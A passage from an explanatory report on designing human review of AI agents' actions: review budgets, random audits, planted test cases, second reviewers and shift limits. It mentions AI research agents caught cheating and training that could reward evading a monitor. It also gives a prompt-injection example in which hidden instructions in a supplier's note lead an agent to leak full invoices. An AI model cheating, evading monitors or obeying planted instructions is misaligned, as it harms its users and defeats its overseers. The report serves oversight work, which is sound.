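| 1 and 6 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The plan that is best according to the estimates beats an even split only if the second queue contains no more than about 2 of the 7 harmful actions. A developer who is unsure of the estimates might prefer to spend 450 minutes on the first queue and 150 on the second, which does almost as well as the best plan if the estimates are right and much better if they are wrong. The students who spread their security budgets evenly had exact figures, so uncertainty does not justify their choice.

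Estimates based on what auditors found in the past can reinforce their own errors. With 31 minutes of review, auditors have only about a 10% chance of catching the one harmful action in the second queue. In most weeks they will find nothing there, so the developer may cut that queue's review time further.

The best split of review time depends on how easy the flags are to check and how much damage the harmful actions would do, as well as the number of harmful actions. If the flags in the second queue were easy enough to check that the 300 in its formula became 30, that queue should get about 68 minutes. If the second queue's harmful action would do six times as much damage as one in the first queue, the time should be split evenly.

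### Why some review should be random

If auditors read only what a monitor flags, they learn nothing about the actions it lets through. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a Claude model checked about 1,600 transcripts of AI research agents and found cheating attempts in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the model caught most of the cheating, because these agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning. However, auditors can't tell from those 39 cases how many others the model missed.

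Suppose people read 100 of the other 1,561 transcripts, chosen at random, and found no cheating. Even if they could recognise every case, the unread transcripts could still contain up to about 45 cases (at 95% confidence), which is more than the monitor found. Random sampling reveals even less when harm is much rarer. If 10 in a million actions are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one.

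A developer can improve those odds by drawing more of the sample from actions that scored just below the threshold or touched sensitive systems, as long as every action has some chance of being selected. Random review doesn't have to take much time from the main queues. In the earlier example, setting aside 60 of the 600 minutes for it would lower the expected catch from 5.2 to 5.0.

Random review also makes it harder to predict what will go unchecked. An engineer who knows that auditors read only deletions may supervise an agent's other commands less carefully. Training can create a similar problem when it rewards a model for harmful behaviour that the monitor never catches. When Anthropic built a classifier for its higher-risk training environments, it changed the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

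Alves and colleagues suggest random assignment for another reason. If software gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse than it should. Giving everyone some randomly chosen cases makes it possible to compare analysts fairly and see whether their performance has changed.

### What machine-made patrol schedules achieved

Software should choose the random cases, because people tend to fall into patterns when they try to be unpredictable. Police and coast guards have used such software for years to decide where to patrol.

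Random checks work best when they favour the places where an attack would do more harm. Suppose police can guard only one of two terminals at a time, and an attack causes a loss of 3 at the first terminal, 1 at the second, and none at whichever is guarded. If police always guard the first, an attacker who has watched them will strike the second and cause a loss of 1. If they toss a coin each day, the attacker will choose the first and cause an average loss of 1.5. If they guard the first on a random 75% of days, an attack on either terminal causes an average loss of 0.75, the lowest they can achieve. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker responds after observing them.

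Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols in this way. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that their earlier schedules rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, but never used the same checkpoint two days in a row. Anyone who saw a checkpoint therefore knew it would be gone the next day.

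Checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, the first full year with ARMOR, compared with 4 in the 15 months before it. Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this increase, because the number of checkpoints varied and they couldn't control for many other changes. Drug offences are also an indirect measure for a system meant to prevent terrorism. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains that real security incidents were too rare for easy evaluation.

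In simulations, three dog teams scheduled by the software protected the terminals better than six assigned with equal probabilities. But the simulated attackers behaved exactly as the software assumed, so this comparison favours the software.

ARMOR also reduced officers' discretion over which cars to search. As a result, they searched more airport employees, who weren't used to being searched, according to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008). Officers had probably been letting familiar people through. An auditor who chooses which cases to skip might likewise go easy on a trusted team or a familiar agent.

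The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) acknowledges that human scheduling made its patrol times, routes and activities predictable. In April 2011, the Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the Port of Boston with a program called PROTECT. In *PROTECT* (2012), An, Shieh and colleagues compared patrols before and after the change. Before it, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and crews didn't consistently visit the most valuable targets most often. Afterward, patrols were no longer scarce on any day, and the most valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

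A Coast Guard team that plays the role of attackers judged that the new patrols deterred attacks better. Crews also reported illicit activity for the first time, although the service had added no boats or staff. But the same team had given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedules may explain only part of the improvement. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that the Coast Guard later used PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and other ports, and acknowledges that evaluations of such systems could be quite limited.

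The Boston users sometimes doubted that the schedules were random. They asked why one area kept recurring, which happened because its targets were far more valuable than others. They also noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. But if each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, chance alone will leave about two hours unused on average. An organisation that introduces random audits may have to explain such results, or staff will be tempted to "correct" the schedule.

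These programs assume an attacker who studies the patrols. Random audits won't deter an agent that deletes the wrong files through carelessness, because it isn't studying them. For auditors, the main benefit of random audits is finding harm that the monitor missed.

### Automatic blocking and better monitors

Some decisions may not need an auditor, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. Whether blocking is better than flagging depends on how much disruption or review time each false alarm causes. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 1,000 such actions a day will be wrongly blocked about four times. If the agent can finish its work another way, those blocks may be less of a burden than the 20 minutes an auditor would need to read four flags. They would do much more harm if they interrupted an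 urgent repair to a live system.

A developer can also combine the two. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and restarted most of them once the new classifier was in place, but kept some paused until a person could review them. A paused environment can do no harm, so a backlog of these reviews only delays training. Reviewers have less reason to rush than when a harmful action may already be spreading.

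Better automated triage can help more than better auditors. In the opening example, the strict threshold sent auditors 6 of the harmful actions, so even perfect auditors could catch only 6. If a stronger monitor also flagged 100 actions but 8 of them were harmful, auditors who catch 80% of the harmful actions they review would catch 6.4 on average. But a stronger model may not improve triage that much. When Turan replaced one Claude model with a more capable one, dangerous actions fell only from about 37% to 35% of the actions let through, averaged over different thresholds. The test set consisted mostly of hard cases, so the gain might be larger in ordinary work.

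A second check helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Two monitors built on similar models may share many errors, and so may a monitor and an auditor working from the same incomplete record. For example, Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed.

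Agreement between a monitor and people can therefore be misleading. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not, according to IT Brief UK. This is a good sign, but the comparison leaves out any harmful action that neither the employees nor the monitor detected.

People can help correct a classifier even if they rarely catch what it misses. A classifier may make the same mistake every time an action recurs, while different people may judge that action differently. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of recognising the harm and they judge independently, 59 reviews give about a 95% chance that at least one reviewer will recognise it. The developer can then fix the classifier for every later case. But reviewers will see the harmful actions a classifier misses only if they spend some of their time reviewing actions it has allowed.

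## How should reviews be run, and how can missed cases be counted?

Auditors may dismiss harmful cases even after their team has selected them for review. Airports, hospitals and laboratories have tried several ways to prevent this, such as planting known targets or giving each case to two people. Researchers have tested very few of these methods on people who review AI actions.

### Planting harmful cases in the queue

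A planted test case is a known harmful example put into the review queue to see whether auditors catch it. Planted cases also make harmful examples less rare in the queue, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Many airports use them for both purposes. Software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

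*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting test cases improves detection. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Each student also did a version with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. Students found more of the ordinary targets in that version, whether the extra displays came in a single burst or one at a time, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, planting raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%.

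Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with imitation mammograms. They compared having two people examine every image with having one person examine each image and spend the time saved on images with planted tumours, so that 44% of images contained a tumour. Both methods took the same amount of work. Planting probably raised the hit rate, but it also nearly tripled the false alarm rate, to about 20%. People became more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

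The difference may come from how easily people could confuse targets with harmless items. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, whereas the imitation tumours resembled the background. Many AI actions are more like the tumours, since a careless deletion can look just like an authorised one. Auditors who see planted cases will therefore probably escalate more harmless actions too.

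Short bursts of frequent targets have the same drawback, and their effect wears off within a few dozen cases. Planting cases one at a time avoids long interruptions and lets a team see whether performance changes during the day. The team doesn't need to keep the practice secret, since Chen and Howe told participants to expect planted targets and explained why.

Auditors should learn at once when they miss a planted case. Becker and colleagues found that planting cases helped even without feedback, but feedback seemed to help people find the kind of target they rarely saw planted. Auditors should not be told every time they correctly dismiss an ordinary case, because constant feedback strengthens the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experimenters who raised detection by falsely telling people they had missed targets. An employer who did this would give auditors good reason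 to distrust all later feedback.

Planted cases take time to review and effort to make realistic. In Anthropic's study of coding testers, each person was given only one planted command, so the study couldn't show whether planting makes people more careful.

### Estimating how many cases auditors miss

The hit rate on planted cases is the number caught divided by the number planted. If auditors catch a share *h* of *n* planted cases, the 95% margin of error is about

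1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*).

If auditors catch 25 of 50, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, so their true hit rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%.

The formula gives a margin of zero when auditors miss nothing, which is wrong. In that case, the team can find the highest true miss rate *m* that would still leave a 5% chance of no misses in *n* cases by solving (1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05. The answer is close to 3/*n*. With 200 cases and none missed, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

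| Planted cases | Margin if auditors catch half | Highest plausible miss rate if they catch all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 14% |
| 50 | 14 points | 6% |
| 100 | 10 points | 3% |
| 200 | 7 points | 1.5% |

The hit rate also gives an estimate of how many real cases auditors missed. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 planted cases, or 60%, and find 6 real harmful actions in the same month. If they catch real cases at the same rate, about 10 harmful actions reached them and they missed about 4. Given the margin of error in the hit rate, they could have missed between 2 and 7, and chance variation in the number of real cases they caught widens that range further.

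This estimate leaves out harmful actions that never reached an auditor. To count those, the team has to plant cases upstream of the monitor instead of in the review queue, as Anthropic did when its filter let through four of five staged transcripts. Planting cases at both points shows whether the monitor or the auditors miss more of the harmful cases.

### When planted cases give a false picture

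All these figures rest on the assumption that auditors treat planted cases like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, checked this assumption at a European airport where screeners caught 88% of planted images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images. The ratings imply that about 34% of the airport's planted images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag.

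Screeners who recognise such images can score well without being good at finding real weapons. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The items and working conditions may have differed from those behind the 88% figure, so the realism of the images may not explain the whole gap. But a hit rate on planted images is weak evidence of safety until someone has checked it against a more realistic test.

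An AI developer can make planted cases more realistic by taking a real trajectory, changing one action, and then changing everything that follows from it. A password theft inserted into an unrelated task would be much easier to spot. After auditors have judged the cases, the developer can also ask them which ones they think were planted. If the auditors guess much better than chance, the measured hit rate is probably too high.

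Planting test cases may not help reviewers find kinds of harm that nobody planted. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os but planted only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. In the next experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result. An auditor who keeps seeing planted deletions may similarly look for deletions and miss an inconspicuous change to someone's access rights.

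Varying the planted cases might help reviewers find rare harms. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people became better at finding a rare tool when a different tool appeared often, but seeing water bottles often didn't help them find guns. A team could plant several versions of each kind of harm, add examples from new incidents, and ask outsiders to invent cases. The team would still need to review some actions at random, because planted cases don't cover harms that nobody has imagined.

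A third problem is extra false alarms, which the team can measure by including cases it knows are harmless. The team also needs a way to keep escalated test cases from triggering a real emergency response.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in agents' output and giving reviewers a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss them. They warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measure. An auditor whose bonus depends on meeting a hit-rate target, for example, has a reason to learn what planted cases look like.

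### Showing the evidence before the monitor's verdict

Hiding the monitor's verdict at first is meant to limit automation bias. Analysts in Bono's trial missed far more malicious emails when an AI had wrongly cleared them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. This also leaves a record of how often the machine's verdict changes reviewers' minds, and whether their decisions improve as a result.

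*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of giving people evidence without a verdict. The test used actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to send an accountant only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the accountant. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

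Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The groups saw different amounts of information.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
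| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have prevented many unsafe approvals, but reviews took more than twice as long and people refused a few more harmless requests. The benefit of organising the same facts better is uncertain. After adjustment, the better display lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

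Nobody in the experiment saw a verdict, so it can't show whether seeing one later is better than seeing it first. A developer could test this by randomly choosing which cases show the verdict at the start. Delaying the verdict would probably slow reviews, because the monitor's explanation can direct an auditor straight to the suspicious step. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the explanation after the auditor has recorded a first decision, then let them change that decision.

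Sorting the queue by score would reveal much of the verdict to reviewers. A team can avoid this by choosing the day's cases by score and then shuffling them.

### Requiring a specific reason

Requiring auditors to give reasons should stop them from dismissing cases just because they feel familiar, as some security analysts did. Mitchell and colleagues propose questioning reviewers at important moments, for example by asking what assumption an approval rests on, but they report no test of whether this improves decisions about AI actions.

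A useful reason for closing a case would be specific enough for another person to check. "Looks routine" could apply to almost any case, but "in the second message, the user asked for this folder to be deleted" is either true or false. If the auditor can't find that message, they learn before closing the case that the user may not have requested the deletion. Requiring such a reason may help most when the agent's summary sounds convincing, because the auditor has to go back to the record.

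Writing a reason takes perhaps half a minute per case, and auditors may start pasting in the same sentence. A team could require reasons for a random half of its cases and compare the share of planted cases that auditors catch in each half. If the reasons don't help auditors catch more, the team should drop them or keep them only for severe cases.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer, like a second monitor, helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. The rules must also let either reviewer escalate a case alone. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of harmful cases and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless ones.

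| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two can escalate, unrelated mistakes | 91% | 10% |
| Both must agree to escalate, unrelated mistakes | 49% | 0.25% |
| Two auditors who make identical mistakes | 70% | 5% |

Organisations often ask a senior person to confirm escalations, as in the third row. This saves the senior person's time but misses more harmful cases. The second person has to review dismissals to raise the hit rate.

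Real reviewers make mistakes that are related but not identical. Chen and Howe cite laboratory research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Becker and colleagues note that a different experiment found a benefit from two searchers, so the evidence is mixed. If the record under review is incomplete, improving it might help more than adding another reviewer.

Breast screening programmes in England and the Australian state of Victoria have two experts examine each woman's mammograms independently. In Victoria, a third expert settles disagreements. In sequential review, the second reviewer knows the first one's decision and might defer to it, much as analysts defer to an AI. None of the studies here compared independent and sequential review for AI actions, but hiding the first decision takes almost no effort.

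Independent review also gives another way to estimate missed cases, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two auditors review the same cases. The first finds 8 harmful actions, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's cases, so they probably found about half of all the harmful actions, which puts the total at about 12. Together the auditors found 10, so they missed about 2. If both overlook the same subtle kinds of harm, the true number is higher. A high estimate is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is only weak evidence that few cases were missed.

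Reviewing everything twice doubles the work, so a small team may have to limit second reviews to the most dangerous kinds of action and a random sample of dismissals.

### Shift length and rotation

Short shifts are a remedy for lost vigilance, but recent field studies don't support a strict time limit. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), that limit didn't come from research on X-ray screening. In the study, which ran for about four months, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit.

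The hit rate of screeners on longer sessions fell over time only when the workload was high, as they sped up to keep pace. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study with a similar result. When screeners had to judge more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At slower speeds, it stayed stable.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked at mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts. As the experts read 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, the share of cancers they detected didn't fall. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, so false alarms became rarer. They also became faster. The trial that produced these data tested whether it helped to have the two experts on each batch read the cases in opposite orders, so that they wouldn't both be tired for the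 same ones, but this made no difference to detection.

People in both studies could choose when to stop, so tired people may have stopped. The results therefore support flexible breaks more than long compulsory shifts. They also conflict with the smaller study mentioned earlier, in which radiologists' hit rate fell over 100 readings, and with the decline among Anthropic's coding testers, though prompts that interrupt other work may be more tiring than reviewing at one's own pace.

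For auditors, a limit on cases per hour seems more useful than a short time limit. Both limits take up staff time. Breaks can also reduce accuracy, since the mammogram readers recalled more women just after one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, and between work with and without AI, but report no trial of this among auditors. Rotation might keep auditors from getting too used to one team's habits, but it also removes people who know what is normal for that team.

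### Auditors who gain nothing from approval

People who want a task finished have a reason to approve whatever finishes it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who review an AI's actions should not benefit from approving them, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. These recommendations are sensible but untested for AI review. Separate auditors should still be able to ask users what they wanted, but the auditors should make the final decision.

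Asking users to set limits before they want a particular action approved doesn't solve the problem. In Yan's simulation, people who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who judged each action. Some of the rule-writers joined late, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, which was 25 percentage points among the first 94 participants.

The people who test auditors may need independence too. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported on covert tests in which role players try to get banned items past airport screeners. After testing by an independent contractor, the Transportation Security Administration had judged the pass rates from one such programme unreliable. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the results, but without the outside check the agency might have kept trusting them. GAO also found that some airports hadn't submitted their results on planted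 images, partly because of incompatible software. An AI developer can avoid both problems by having someone outside the review team choose and score the planted cases, and by recording results automatically.

### One day for a team of three

Suppose three auditors each review cases for four hours a day and need about five minutes per case. They could divide their 720 minutes a day as follows.

| Work | Cases | Minutes |
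|---|---|---|
| Flags with the highest scores | 80 | 400 |
| Random checks of actions that the monitor didn't flag | 14 | 70 |
| Planted cases | 10 | 50 |
| Second reviews | 24 | 120 |
| Feedback and discussion | | 80 |

The first three groups go into one shuffled queue of 104 cases, so an auditor can't tell why a case is there. If 1% of the flags are harmful, planting harmful cases raises their share of the queue from about 1% to 10%. The team records any flags beyond the 80 as unread instead of closing them, and automatic blocks stay in place until those flags are read.

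For each case, the auditor reads the request, the permissions and the actions, then enters a decision and the line of the record that supports it. The software shows the monitor's verdict only after that. The auditor may then change the decision but must say why, and the software keeps both versions. Auditors take breaks when they need them and stop for the day after about 43 cases each, even if more are waiting.

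Twenty-one of the 24 second reviews cover a random sample of the day's dismissals. The other three cover planted cases that a colleague has already judged, to measure how often two auditors make the same mistake. The second auditor doesn't see the first decision, and the third auditor settles disagreements. Auditors hear about a missed planted case immediately, but don't discuss it until the day's second reviews are over.

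Making the planted cases may take the most time. At half an hour each, ten a day would take someone five hours. Showing every case to all three auditors would cut that to under two hours, but the team would learn less from 200 results on 67 cases than from 200 results on 200 cases. A language model could draft cases faster, though auditors might learn to recognise its style.

After 20 working days, the team has about 200 results. Suppose the developer lets its agents work freely on the assumption that auditors catch at least 60% of the harmful actions they see. The team should agree in advance what each result would mean:

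- **134 or more caught:** the true hit rate is probably above 60%, and the arrangement can continue.
- **107 to 133 caught:** the result is unclear, so the team keeps testing and sends more dismissals to a second auditor.
- **106 or fewer caught:** the true hit rate is probably below 60%, and the developer stops relying on human review.

In the last case, the developer would no longer let an auditor's approval release a blocked action, and would withdraw any permissions it had given agents because people were checking their actions. Auditors could still read cases to find the monitor's mistakes. The team should apply the rule once a month, because daily checks would trigger it by chance more often. It also shouldn't rank individual auditors on a month's results, since each auditor would have only about 67 results, with a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points.

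Auditors can have an acceptable average hit rate and still miss every case of one kind of harm. If they miss all ten planted cases in which an agent changes access rights, their true hit rate for such cases is probably below 26%, and the developer should stop relying on them to catch these changes, whatever their overall hit rate. If auditors can tell planted cases from real ones, even catching 200 out of 200 planted cases wouldn't justify relying on them.
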